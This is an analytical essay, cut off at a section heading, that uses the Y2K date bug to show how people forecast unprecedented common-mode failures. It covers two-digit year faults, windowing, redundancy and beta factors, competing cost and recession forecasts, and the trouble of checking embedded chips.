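# Y2K as a test case for forecasting unprecedented common-mode technology failures

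## The date fault and why past failures could not predict it

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a fault in how computer systems handled dates. From the 1950s onwards, programmers commonly stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1968 became 68. On 1 January 2000 the digits would become 00, which these programs could not distinguish from 1900. Payroll systems, bank ledgers and airport equipment all over the world had this fault, as did some embedded systems (processors with their program built into a piece of equipment), so many systems could fail at about the same time. Governments and firms spent years on repairs. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $500 billion, but warned that the evidence for the figure is thin. Thomas had led the international Y2K practice at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s.

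Before deciding how much to spend, people had to estimate how bad the failure would be, and nobody had ever seen it happen. People trying to forecast how AI systems might fail together have a similar shortage of records, which is a good reason to revisit Y2K now.

### How a two-digit year breaks a program

In 1999, a program calculates the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, which is correct. A year later, it calculates 00 − 65 = −65. The result depends on the rest of the code. A program that drops the minus sign gets 65 and may start paying a pension. Another may reject the record as impossible, and a third that can't handle negative numbers may stop. None of them can calculate the correct age, 35, because the data doesn't include the century.

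Comparisons and sorting go wrong for the same reason. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the audit office of the US Congress, listed both alongside calculations as operations at risk. A shop terminal that checks a card in 1997 with an expiry date in 2000 compares 00 with 97 and refuses the card as expired. A file sorted by date puts records from 2000 before those from 1999, so a program looking for the newest entry misses them. Two-digit years could also cause errors well before 2000, wherever a date fell outside the 1900s. In 1992, according to Thomas, a 104-year-old woman in Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88" and 92 − 88 = 4.

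Storing years as two digits made sense at first because memory was expensive and a punched card held only 80 characters. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts the price of memory in an early-1960s IBM machine at about $1 per byte. The habit continued after memory became cheap, largely because new software had to exchange data with old software. Programmers also didn't expect their work to last. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself in the 1960s and 1970s, had been proud of the space he saved, and had never imagined them running for more than a few years.

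Several related faults went under the same name. In many personal computers, the battery-powered clock chip advanced only the two-digit year and left the century, which was stored in a separate memory location, at 19. At the rollover from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000, such a machine could pass the year 1900 to its operating system, DOS. DOS accepted no date before 1980, so it fell back to one in that year. Often the owner could fix this by setting the date once by hand. But Thomas also describes a version of the start-up software from 1994 and 1995 that forced the clock back to 1994. Owners could not override it and had to replace either that software or the computer.

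The leap-year rule was another source of errors. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100, unless they are also divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who knew only the first part of the rule got 2000 right by luck, and some who knew only the first two parts got it wrong. Other programmers had used 99 to mark the last record in a file, because it sorted to the end, and 00 to mark records the program should skip. Once real dates reached those values, a program could treat live data as a marker. For 99, this problem would arise in 1999 at the latest.

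### Expansion and windowing

Remediation meant finding, repairing, replacing and testing systems with the fault. Owners who kept an old program mostly chose between two repairs.

Date expansion, which was the better but more expensive repair, turns every two-digit year into a four-digit one. This removes the ambiguity permanently, but it requires changing the programs, files and databases together and coordinating the change with every other organisation that exchanges data with them.

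Windowing keeps the two digits and adds a rule for inferring the century from a cut-off year. In the Senate Special Committee's example, the cut-off is 1950, so the program treats 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. The subtraction above then becomes 2000 − 1965 = 35. The code change is small and local, hence cheap, but programmers could easily miss a place that needed it. Connected systems also had to use the same cut-off, or two firms could each repair their own system correctly and still corrupt each other's data. Thomas gives an example with a 1920 cut-off, under which the year 35 means 1935, whereas under the committee's rule it means 2035. Windowing also only postpones the fault, which returns when the two-digit year reaches the cut-off again.

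The British standards body BSI accepted both repairs. In January 1997 it published four rules for handling dates, the third of which allowed a system either to state the century explicitly or to infer it by an unambiguous rule.

### Why a backup did not help

Critical equipment usually has a spare, which works very well against ordinary breakdowns. If two units each have a 0.01 probability of failing over some period, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

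Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that strikes both at once. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, splits a unit's failure rate into an independent part and a shared part (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*). Here the independent part is 0.009 and the shared part is 0.001. The probability that both units fail independently in the same period is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081, and the probability that the shared cause makes both fail is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the first answer, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the shared cause.

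| Share of failures from a shared cause | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| One tenth | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column shows that a third unit makes the system a hundred times safer when failures are independent, but makes almost no difference when a tenth of them are shared. The date fault came close to the bottom row, because two identical controllers with the same fault and the same calendar fail together, so the chance of losing both is just the chance of losing one. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, made this point in 1999 about programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run machinery by reading sensors and switching outputs. In a passage that Thomas reproduces, it warned that "redundancy is no help here", because the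 backup is of similar design.

A common-mode failure is the failure of many systems, including backups of the same design, from one shared cause. (Rausand and Lundteigen treat it as one kind of "common cause failure", and add that engineers have never agreed on a definition of the wider term.) It requires a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes many units to that cause, such as the same design or the same software. For Y2K, the root cause was the missing century, and the coupling came from a programming convention that almost everybody followed and a calendar that everybody shared.

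A cascade, by contrast, is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it, as when a power cut stops the pumps at a waterworks. Those pumps are not faulty and will run again when the power returns. If they had stopped because their own controllers had the date fault, restoring the power would not restart them. Stored supplies and looser connections limit a cascade, whereas a common-mode failure calls for removing the cause or using units of different design. Both produce correlated failures, which occur together more often than independent failures would, so an observer cannot tell them apart just by counting the systems that are down.

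Y2K threatened to combine the two. A program that kept running with wrong dates would be harder to notice than one that stopped at midnight, and it could send bad data to connected systems. The Senate Special Committee worried that errors would pass through these interfaces into numerous other systems, presumably including some that their owners had already repaired.

### What forecasters knew, and what they did not

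By the late 1990s, forecasters knew both the arithmetic behind the date fault and when it would cause trouble, which is more warning than most disasters give. Programs that checked future card expiry dates had to handle the year 2000 early, and programs that ran only occasionally would reach it late, but everyone expected most of the trouble when the year changed.

The number of systems with the fault was uncertain. The Senate Special Committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs, in more than 500 programming languages. Many owners had lost track of their own code. Thomas addressed 60 departmental IT directors from a single large British group and found that none was confident of rebuilding the key systems without introducing errors. Official inventories ran late. GAO reported that only half of 24 US departments and major agencies had finished assessing their systems by the end of August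 1997, and the other half accounted for about 70 percent of the expected federal cost. In industry, most of the information came from firms reporting on themselves, often under their lawyers' supervision, which the Senate Special Committee compared to letting students grade their own tests.

Even a single machine could be hard to check. Kopp (1999), in *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, traced a date through five layers: the clock chip, the software that reads the chip, the system's libraries, the application's libraries and the application itself. A fault in any one of them is enough to cause a failure. If each layer had a 95 percent chance of being sound, independently of the rest, all five would be sound only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Both the 95 percent figure and the independence are invented, because nobody had good numbers to use.

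Finding the fault also did not settle how much it mattered. Kopp pointed out that many embedded systems don't use dates at all, and that many others use them only to stamp a log. A log dated 1900 is a nuisance, but the same wrong date in a calculation might crash a task, which might or might not bring down the rest of the system. Kopp expected serious consequences from only a small handful of systems, but identifying them meant examining each system and testing where necessary.

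The third unknown was how far failures would spread. After nine hearings and a year of research, the Senate Special Committee expected some disruption and had no data pointing to national collapse, but could not say how extensive the disruption would be. The MIT Technology Review columnist behind *Why 2K?* (1999) had similarly told the television programme *60 Minutes* a few months earlier that there would be a few pretty bad situations and probably no catastrophe, but that "nobody knows".

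The record of ordinary software failures was long, but those failures came one at a time. The record supplied base rates, which are figures for how often something has happened, or how long it has taken, in comparable past cases. GAO, for example, stated that formal testing finds about 80 to 90 percent of the errors in a system and that the rest turn up in use. The Senate Special Committee put the cost of recovering from a critical failure at $20,000 to $3.5 million and the average time at 3 to 15 days. A firm recovers in three days when its programmers are free, its supplier answers the telephone and its bank is open. If thousands of firms need the same few specialists in the same week, the old average is probably a poor guide to how long the last of them will wait.

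The frequency of failure has a worse problem, because individual failure rates don't show whether systems will fail together. If 1,000 systems are each down one day in a hundred and fail independently, about 10 are down on any given day, and there are almost never more than 30 down at once. If they always fail together, all 1,000 are down one day in a hundred and none are down on the other days. Each system's failure rate is the same in both cases, but someone who watches the second case for a month will most likely see no failures at all. With Y2K, the shared cause had not yet struck, so the record contained no day of the kind that forecasters needed to study.

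Y2K had partial precedents. On 4 January 1975 the date overflowed the space allotted to it in the DECsystem-10 family of computers and caused numerous crashes, but that was a single manufacturer's product in a much less computerised world. Early Y2K failures were more relevant. The Senate Special Committee cited a survey of 128 large US companies by the consultancy Cap Gemini, in which 7 percent had met a Y2K problem by December 1997 and 37 percent by March 1998. This was good evidence that the fault was real and common, but much weaker evidence about the rollover, because these failures too had come one or two at a time, to firms whose suppliers and repair staff were still at work.

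### From the first warnings to 2000

- **1958:** The American programmer Bob Bemer notices the problem while working on genealogical software. He spends much of the next two decades trying to interest the computer industry and the US government.
- **1977:** Peter de Jager, a new computer operator at IBM in Canada, tells his manager that a banking system will not work in 2000. The manager laughs, as Time later reported.
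- **1993:** De Jager publishes "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*, the article that brings the problem to wide notice.
- **1995:** A May survey of 535 British organisations finds 70 percent of IT managers fully aware of the problem but only 15 percent of senior managers. Just 8 percent of the organisations have done a full audit. In June the programmer David Eddy coins the name "Y2K" in an e-mail.
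- **1996:** By December the New York Stock Exchange has finished its repairs, after seven years and $30 million.
- **1997:** Most British audit firms have by now told clients that they will need proof that critical systems can cope with 2000 before the auditors approve their accounts.
- **1998:** The US Senate sets up its special committee in April. In May the leaders of the G8 countries take up Y2K at their summit in Birmingham.
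- **1999:** The Senate committee reports in February, the month in which the International Y2K Cooperation Center begins work.
- **2000:** The rollover comes on 1 January, and the disputed leap day on 29 February.

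## Forecasts of system failure and recession, 1995–1999

Forecasters had no earlier rollover to study, so they started from things they could count or look up: how far firms had got with their repairs, how much code existed, and how far a past oil shortage had cut output. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Economic Impact of Y2K*, Rob Jones (1997) set out the further steps needed to forecast damage. A forecaster must estimate how much there is to repair, how much work the repairs will take, which systems will fail anyway, and which others will fail because they depend on those, before estimating the financial damage. Each estimate depends on the one before it, so if the first four each introduce a twofold overestimate, the financial estimate starts out 16 times too high.

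### Gartner's ratings of firms and countries

The Gartner Group, an American information technology research and advisory firm, produced some of the most widely quoted ratings. Every quarter it surveyed about 15,000 companies and government agencies in 87 countries. Its research director, Lou Marcoccio, explained the method at a Senate Special Committee hearing on 7 October 1998, published as *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999).

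Gartner first rated each organisation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 it had not started. Level 1 meant somebody was in charge and had begun an inventory, and level 2 covered the detailed inventory. By the end of level 3 the organisation had repaired a fifth of its mission-critical systems, and by the end of level 4 it had repaired the rest of them. Level 5 covered everything else.

Gartner had found that a mid-size organisation took 30 months on average from starting work to completing level 4. The hearing took place 15 months before the date change, so a mid-size firm just starting would be only about half-way through when it arrived. Gartner combined this finding with its records of earlier date failures by industry and company size, and sorted industries and countries into four groups. For each group, it predicted the share of companies that would suffer at least one mission-critical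 failure.

| Companies with at least one mission-critical failure | Industries in the group | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals | United States, United Kingdom, Australia |
| 33% | Telecommunications, retail, aerospace | France, Italy, Mexico |
| 50% | Power, water, oil | Germany, Japan, India |
| 66% | Health care, food processing, government agencies | Russia, China, Nigeria |

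Gartner predicted that 30 to 50 percent of companies and agencies worldwide would have such a failure by the end of March 2000.

The forecasts relied mostly on what organisations reported about themselves. Marcoccio wrote in ESJ's *Y2K World Status Update* (1999) that Gartner adjusted the answers for self-reporting bias and added its analysts' observations. Outsiders could not check the adjustment. The Senate Special Committee complained that consultants would not reveal client information, which made their models hard to verify, and it treated their forecasts "with some skepticism".

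The committee also had a rival index by the computer scientist Howard Rubin, which divided each country's progress by the progress it should have made by then. The United States scored 0.87, Russia 0.83 and Australia 0.81. Rubin's index therefore put Russia slightly ahead of Australia, while Gartner had put Australia in its best group and Russia in its worst. The two measures differ somewhat, since a country can be on schedule with a poor plan. Gartner's own ratings were also not very stable. Earlier in 1998, according to Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely*, it had expected two thirds of companies in India, Argentina and Venezuela to have a major failure, and half of those in Mexico. The list that the Senate published moved all four countries up a group.

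A bigger difficulty is Gartner's broad definition of failure, which covered inaccurate data as well as any interruption to a business operation. A failure was mission-critical if it led to a shutdown, a health hazard, considerable loss of revenue, a significant legal expense or a significant loss of customers. A hospital that lost a lot of money by sending out wrong bills therefore counted toward the 66 percent, as did one that had to close. Gartner also expected 90 percent of failures to last less than three days. If each affected company had just one failure, the 66 percent forecast implies that about 7 percent of companies would have a failure lasting three days or more. Marcoccio did not find this reassuring, because he expected millions of failures worldwide and even a tenth of those would be a great many. He also expected some to last more than 15 days.

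Gartner's percentages are hard to score, because a company with a costly billing error had little reason to announce it. Its infrastructure forecasts are easier to score. For the United States, Gartner predicted isolated and minor problems with power and telephones, which was about right. For the worst-rated countries, it predicted widespread, moderately severe power and telephone losses and widespread, very severe trouble in government services, but neither occurred.

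Gartner had revised its forecast before then. In August 1999 Marcoccio said the New Year would "probably" go by "somewhat unnoticed" (Brown and Campbell, 1999, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*). Gartner also found that small and mid-size companies had nearly caught up with large ones. At the October 1998 hearing Marcoccio had put small companies two and a half to three years behind, so by Gartner's figures they had closed most of that gap in ten months.

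This counts against the 30-month rule, on which the forecast relied heavily. An average measured when the deadline was far away is probably a poor guide to how fast people work when it is close. Small companies may also have had less to do themselves. They bought most of their software, and once a supplier had repaired a package, all its customers could install the repair. A model that rates each firm separately will tend to miss the effect of these shared repairs.

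### When a measure of readiness became a forecast of harm

According to the Senate Special Committee, US federal agencies reported in late 1998 that 61 percent of their mission-critical systems were ready for 2000. This figure measured readiness, not how likely the other 39 percent were to fail or what would happen if they did. Gartner's percentages were forecasts of failures, but many readers also took them as forecasts of the consequences.

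The Senate Special Committee misstated Gartner's forecasts twice in its report of February 1999. In the chapter on other countries, it wrote that over half of the systems in the two worst-rated groups would suffer some interruption. Gartner had forecast the share of companies with at least one failure, which would include a company where only one of 100 critical systems failed. In the passage on food, the committee turned Gartner's forecast of failures at 66 percent of companies into a better than 66 percent chance of at least one mission-critical failure in the industry. This understated the forecast, because if two thirds of several thousand food companies were going to have a failure, at least one failure was practically certain.

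Australia's foreign ministry forecast economic harm as well as system failures. According to released cabinet papers reported by The Canberra Times, it told ministers on 4 March 1999 that up to 50 percent of governments and companies worldwide would have "at least one mission critical system failure", and that the total cost could reach $3.2 trillion. The wording and the 50 percent match Gartner's testimony. The cost may well be Gartner's too, since its upper estimate of US$2 trillion was worth about that much in Australian dollars. The ministry added that almost 40 percent of Australia's trade was with countries at high or extreme risk, among them Japan, Germany and China. This warning about trade rested partly on a survey of Japanese firms' progress with repairs.

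Brown and Campbell, who wrote for the US Department of Commerce, warned against using country ratings as probabilities in calculations. The ratings gave "only an indication of risk", they wrote. Gartner itself had told clients to rely on data about specific companies.

Two surveys from 1999 suggest that a company could have Y2K failures without serious harm to its business. Cap Gemini found that 75 percent of the largest US companies had already had a Y2K failure. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) lists the effects as financial miscalculation or loss (92 percent), processing disruptions (84 percent) and business disruptions (2 percent). In a July poll of American manufacturers, about a third expected a small fraction of their critical systems to fail or malfunction, but 97 percent expected little or no effect on the company. The companies were reporting on themselves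 and had reasons to sound confident, but it is hard to see why they would admit to the failures and conceal only the consequences.

### Counting the world's code

Capers Jones, of Software Productivity Research, started instead from the amount of software in existence. The method was to count the programs, estimate their size and how much of their code handled dates, and multiply by the cost of repair. Jones measured size in function points, a unit based on what a program does rather than how many lines it has. Tech Monitor summarised the inputs as 36 million applications, 1.7 billion function points, 1.9 million developers available for the repairs, and 8 percent of code sensitive to dates.

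In a version dated 23 January 1997, Jones put the worldwide cost of Y2K at more than $1.6 trillion. Gartner's estimate at the time was $300 billion to $600 billion. The Senate Special Committee attributed part of the gap to the more than $300 billion that Jones had included for lawsuits and damages, which Gartner had left out. Without that amount, Jones's estimate is still about $1.3 trillion, at least double Gartner's.

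The cost per unit was uncertain in all such estimates. QSM, a firm that sold methods for estimating software projects, used a rule of thumb of about a dollar per line of code, or $100 per function point. At that price, 1.7 billion function points would cost $170 billion. This falls within Gartner's range of $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States alone, so perhaps Jones's 1.7 billion covered only American software. QSM also reported that the Mason Shoe Company expected to spend $500,000 to fix and test its three million lines of code, though the work should have cost $3.27 million at about that rate.

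Many large firms at first underestimated the cost of their own Y2K repairs, as is common in software projects. By December 1998 AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million. Worldwide estimates based on the total amount of code, by contrast, look high.

The best figures for actual spending are rough. Brown and Campbell estimated the American total at about $100 billion for 1995 to 2001, but were confident only that it would be at least $50 billion and was unlikely to exceed $150 billion. Gartner's range for the United States starts at $150 billion, the top of theirs. Jones's worldwide total is three to five times Thomas's later estimate of $300 billion to $500 billion.

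Even a perfect count of code would have forecast only the cost of repair, not the damage that repair would prevent. Most of the money went on finding date faults and on testing, and a program costs the same to search whether its fault would stop a factory or misdate a log. The description of *The Year 2000 Software Problem* (Jones, 1997) calls the repairs possibly the "single greatest expense in history", an alarming claim, but one about programmers' wages. *Possible damages from the year 2000 problem* (Jones, 1999) addressed the consequences separately. It argued that the fault would have been invisible in 1950 and a minor annoyance in 1975, but had become dangerous because every industry now relied on software. This is a good reason to expect more harm than in 1975, but not a basis for estimating how much more.

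### Yardeni's recession

In the summer of 1997 Ed Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell and later at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a severe global recession caused by Y2K at 30 percent, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. By late March 1998 he had raised it to 60 percent. He later raised it to 70 percent, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*, which was published with 544 days to go until 2000, dating the forecast to 6 July 1998.

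Yardeni based his recession forecast on an analogy with oil. A disruption of the oil supply in 1973 and 1974 led to a recession in which US output fell 3.7 percent over five quarters. Route Fifty's *2000 could cause recession, experts say* (1998) reports that Yardeni told a conference that businesses now depended on information much as they depended on oil, and that "a disruption in information could have the same impact". He expected interruptions to tax collection, air traffic control and the power grid. Banks might also refuse to lend to companies that looked likely to fail in 2000, which could start the recession in 1999, before any of those companies had failed.

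The analogy suggests how bad a recession could be if the loss of information were as large and lasted as long as the loss of oil. It does not show how likely that was, which Yardeni's 60 or 70 percent was supposed to measure. That number was a personal judgement ("At this point, I'd say it's 60 percent"). Yardeni raised it because by July 1998 he could no longer say with any confidence that there was enough time left for repairs.

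The analogy's weak point is duration. Countries short of oil in 1973 could not make more, whereas the owner of a broken payroll program can repair it, or write cheques by hand in the meantime. By 1999 Yardeni was giving a disruption of actual oil supplies as the primary reason for a worldwide recession. Brown and Campbell replied that they saw no reason for an interruption to last more than a few days or weeks, and that there were large stocks of oil in storage and at sea.

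No Y2K recession occurred. One miss does not show that 70 percent was an unreasonable forecast, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. But each revision made Yardeni's forecast less accurate. A common way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, with 0 as a perfect score. By this measure, the first forecast scores 0.09 and the last 0.49, while an uninformed guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Yardeni remained associated with the forecast years later. When Shen (2017) reported a new prediction about the end of an economic expansion, the article advised readers to treat it with some skepticism because of Y2K.

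In *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, written after the rollover, the software engineer Robert Glass attributed the failed forecasts to ignorance. Yardeni had no apparent background in software, and Glass thought the fault lay so deep in programs that only the people who maintained them could judge it. Software experts did no better, however, which makes this explanation less convincing.

### Yourdon's sum of small chances

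Ed Yourdon, one such expert, wrote *Time Bomb 2000*, which popularised an argument that the columnist Larry Seltzer later summarised in eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K*. According to this argument, all our systems are connected, so if one has a 10 percent chance of failing and another has 15 percent, the chances accumulate until widespread failure is inevitable. Seltzer was a hostile critic and may have oversimplified the argument, but many people reasoned this way, and it is worth testing with numbers.

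If ten systems each have a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 65 percent, and with 100 such systems it is over 99.99 percent. The argument is right that at least one failure is nearly certain, but on average only about 10 of the 100 systems will fail, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a thousand.

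The answer changes if the failures share a cause. The right-hand column below shows the extreme case, in which either all ten systems fail or none do.

| | Ten independent systems | Ten systems that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 65% | 10% |
| At least five fail | 0.16% | 10% |
| All ten fail | 0.00000001% | 10% |

If each system's chance of failure stays the same, a shared cause makes it less likely that any system fails, but far more likely that all of them do, than if failures were independent. Adding up the individual chances cannot show which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

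The 65 percent is the chance of a breakdown only if a single failure is enough to cause one, as in a factory that needs all ten of its suppliers and has no stocks or substitutes. Yourdon's emphasis on connections makes most sense in this case. If each supplier's failure has a workaround, such as a rival supplier or a telephone order, and the workaround succeeds nine times in ten, the probability that each link breaks falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The chance that the factory stops then falls from 65 percent to just under 10 percent. Seltzer held that connections had made systems sturdier because they offered more ways round a failure. Brown and Campbell made a similar point about shops, which could take cash or a cheque if the card system went down.

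The left-hand column is too optimistic for Y2K because systems shared the date fault. But the right-hand column is too pessimistic, since the same missing century could stop one program, spoil a calculation in another and do nothing in a third. Brown and Campbell argued that the great variety of software made it less likely that many programs would crash in the same way at once. Many scattered failures occurred in January 2000, most of them small, which is roughly what the arithmetic predicts when systems are diverse and people can work around the broken ones.

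Glass suggested that experts had expected worse because of the projects they saw. Clients call in well-known consultants when a project is in trouble. After some years of seeing only such projects, the consultants come to think that most programmers are incompetent and will not repair the date fault in time. If that is right, the experts had plenty of data, but from a badly skewed sample.

### The calmer official forecasts

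In March 1999, the Australian Treasury took what was still a minority view by disagreeing with the foreign ministry. The Canberra Times reported that the Treasury's comments on the ministry's submission called the warning "overly pessimistic". The Treasury expected the economic impact to be small, though hard to predict, and was puzzled that anyone rated Japan and Germany as high risks. Its main argument was that most economic shocks come as a surprise, but firms knew exactly when this one was due and could arrange other ways to keep producing until the problem was fixed. The Treasury saw a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers as the greatest immediate threat.

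In the United States, Brown and Campbell forecast no more than a "transient effect" on growth in their report of 17 November 1999. They first considered what each kind of firm stood to lose. They expected a firm with many competitors to spend enough to avoid a disaster and accept some smaller risks. A regulated monopoly such as a power company had good reason to fix everything, because it could usually pass its repair costs on to customers and would be in serious trouble if it failed. They then compared these expectations with reports of what firms were doing. Banks, power companies and telephone companies had spent heavily, while schools, health care and small businesses lagged.

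They judged that a foreign country's Y2K problems could seriously hurt the American economy only if the country relied heavily on computers, had prepared badly, mattered a great deal to the United States, and had close links through which the trouble could spread. They found no country that met all four conditions. Canada met all of them except bad preparation. China was less well prepared, but its economy used fewer computers and American exports to it were only 0.2 percent of US output.

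They also looked for base rates. The foreword admitted that Y2K had no close historical analogy, but the report used a partial one, the 1998 stoppage at General Motors. At its peak, 110,000 car workers were out of work, and US growth slowed from 5.5 percent to 1.8 percent in a quarter. Production then caught up, and full-year growth was 3.9 percent, the same as in 1997. Private forecasters expected Y2K to have an even milder effect. The 37 surveyed in May 1999 expected, on average, that it would add 0.3 percent to output that year, mostly because firms would build up stocks and buy equipment early, and subtract 0.3 percent in 2000.

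The General Motors case supports the claim that a large economy can make up lost production. It is weaker evidence about a common-mode failure, because everyone outside the car industry was working normally that summer. Brown and Campbell warned that many simultaneous failures could overwhelm the people available to fix them. They argued that this would not happen, citing evidence of preparation and the early failures, most of which firms had repaired quickly.

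Both official forecasts were right. The Treasury's is more impressive because it came nine months before the rollover and went against another ministry's advice. By mid-November, Brown and Campbell could draw on eight more months of repairs and tests, and even Gartner had become optimistic. Ranking them above someone who made a forecast in 1997 would be unfair without considering how much less that person could know.

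### Forecasts that change what they predict

Defenders of the high forecasts say that the forecasts described what would happen if people did nothing, or that they were meant to spur people to act. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Special Committee, made both arguments at the October 1998 hearing. He said that Y2K could deliver a devastating blow to the world economy if Gartner's predictions were correct and "nothing is done in the 450 days remaining", and that such grave language was meant to reach people who were still unaware.

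The first defence, that people made repairs, works only for forecasts that had not already taken repairs into account. An early Gartner planning assumption, quoted by QSM, was that 90 percent of applications would be affected "without corrective measures". Since firms did take corrective measures, the quiet rollover is not evidence against it. But Gartner did not attach Bennett's condition to the 1998 ratings. Its method allowed for each organisation's chance of finishing its repairs, and it expected half of all companies to have repaired their critical systems by 2000. Yardeni's 70 percent estimate also allowed for continued repairs, which he expected to come too late.

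An alarming forecast might turn out wrong because people believed it, if it led them to do more than the forecaster expected. Brown and Campbell described how this could work. A firm left to itself weighs the cost of a repair against its own expected loss. In an invented example, a repair costs $1 million, and without it there is a 20 percent chance of a failure that would cost the firm $3 million. The expected loss is $600,000, so the firm leaves the system alone, whatever a failure would do to its customers. If public alarm means that a failure would also make the news and drive away another $3 million of business, the expected loss doubles to $1.2 million and the firm makes the repair. If enough firms do this, their repairs prevent the failures that the forecast predicted.

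There is some evidence that the warnings prompted organisations to act. Gartner found that firms which had started on Y2K spent about 5 percent of their technology budgets on it in 1997 and 30 percent in 1998, but spending would have risen anyway as the deadline approached. Marcoccio listed several reasons why organisations had begun work, including a failure of their own, regulation, fear of lawsuits and pressure from customers. He added that many late starters acted because they had heard accounts of possible failures. The warnings therefore probably did some good, mainly among late starters, though no one knows how much any particular forecast contributed.

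Forecasts can also cause the harm they predict. The credit crunch Yardeni predicted could have happened just because bankers believed that some borrowers would fail. If enough households had withdrawn cash or hoarded goods, there would have been shortages even if every computer had worked. The Australian Treasury put this danger first. An alarming forecast could therefore help a power company that acted on it but hurt a bank if it led depositors to withdraw their money.

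This gave people reasons to bias their forecasts beyond the usual ones. Seltzer blamed the high forecasts mostly on consulting fees. Gartner did sell Y2K advice, and Marcoccio recommended one of Gartner's methods to companies and agencies in his testimony. In a 1998 trade association survey of 100 suppliers of repair services, only 12 percent had all the business they could take on. But Gartner lowered its forecast in August 1999, when it still had months left to sell advice, so greed can't fully explain the high forecasts.

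Some organizations wanted low estimates of the risk. The Senate Special Committee reported that companies had told Senate staff off the record that they would rather pay a regulator's fine than see their share price fall. Brown and Campbell wrote at the request of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which was part of the government, and Umpleby observed that optimistic official reports lost credibility once the government had made preventing panic a goal. But some firms were under legal pressure to understate their readiness. In one survey, 22 percent said they were in better shape than their lawyers let them admit.

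A forecaster can partly address this by publishing two numbers, one assuming that nobody acts and one assuming the repairs people are likely to make. Gartner came close to doing so. It estimated that 90 percent of applications would be affected without repairs, and it also told a House of Representatives committee that 30 percent would still be unrepaired at the end of 1999, as Gihyo's *Pacific Connection* reported about three years before the rollover. If Gartner had kept the two figures together and updated both, readers could have seen how much of the danger depended on their own efforts, and critics could have checked the forecasts afterwards.

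## Embedded processors and the failure rate that fell from 2–3% to 0.001%

Gartner and Jones could at least count business programs, or ask the people who ran them. But most owners of embedded systems did not know how many they had, and a fault in one could do physical harm, for example by leaving a valve stuck open in a chemical plant. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that date faults had already turned up in medical treatment devices, water and electricity control systems, runway lighting and building security systems.

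At about that time, forecasters projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail. A year later the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), stated that tests in the last quarter of 1999 had pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent. The forecast had fallen by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000 in about a year. Gartner estimated that 50 billion embedded devices were in daily use, according to the New Zealand Herald. On that count, the projected number of failures fell from 1–1.5 billion to 500,000.

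### Why owners could not simply check

In many firms, the computer department looked after the business software, but nobody was clearly responsible for dates in the machinery. In IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare*, an information technology manager at Cobe, a maker of operating-room equipment, said that no one seemed to claim ownership of the equipment on the factory floor. Checking whether a machine had the fault could mean tracing its parts through several layers of manufacturers, some of which had closed. According to Thomas, one oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

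Power companies had similar trouble. *A Primer on Embedded Systems* (Berger, 1998), written for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explained that specialist firms often designed the processors and sold them to the makers of larger equipment. The company that ran the equipment might therefore employ nobody who understood the processors inside it.

Some chips were also hard to observe. A microprocessor works with separate memory and clock chips, so an engineer can usually watch data moving between them. A microcontroller has the processor, memory and other parts on one piece of silicon, and Berger warned that observing it could be impossible even with special tools. Engineers also had to distinguish two kinds of clock. Every processor needs a clock that supplies millions of timing pulses a second, but only a real-time clock keeps the date. A device without a real-time clock could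 still receive dates from another device, so lacking one did not prove it safe.

Owners could not always repair the faults they found. Turley's *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled* (*Microprocessor Report*, December 1997) explained that simple microcontrollers keep their programs in permanent memory on the chip that cannot be rewritten. The owner might have to replace the whole circuit board. *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (Redmond Channel Partner, 1999) warned that even changing the date by hand could make a device malfunction and become disabled. A consultant to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warned in Process Engineering's *TIME for a change?* that a backup of the same design would not help.

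Owners could not rely on testing a small sample. Dataquest's *Embedded '00's* warned that testing one typical system did not show how others from the same manufacturer would behave. The New Zealand Herald reported that the suspect chips at a waste treatment plant near Auckland came from so many manufacturers that finding one did not help engineers find the next.

### Estimates with different denominators

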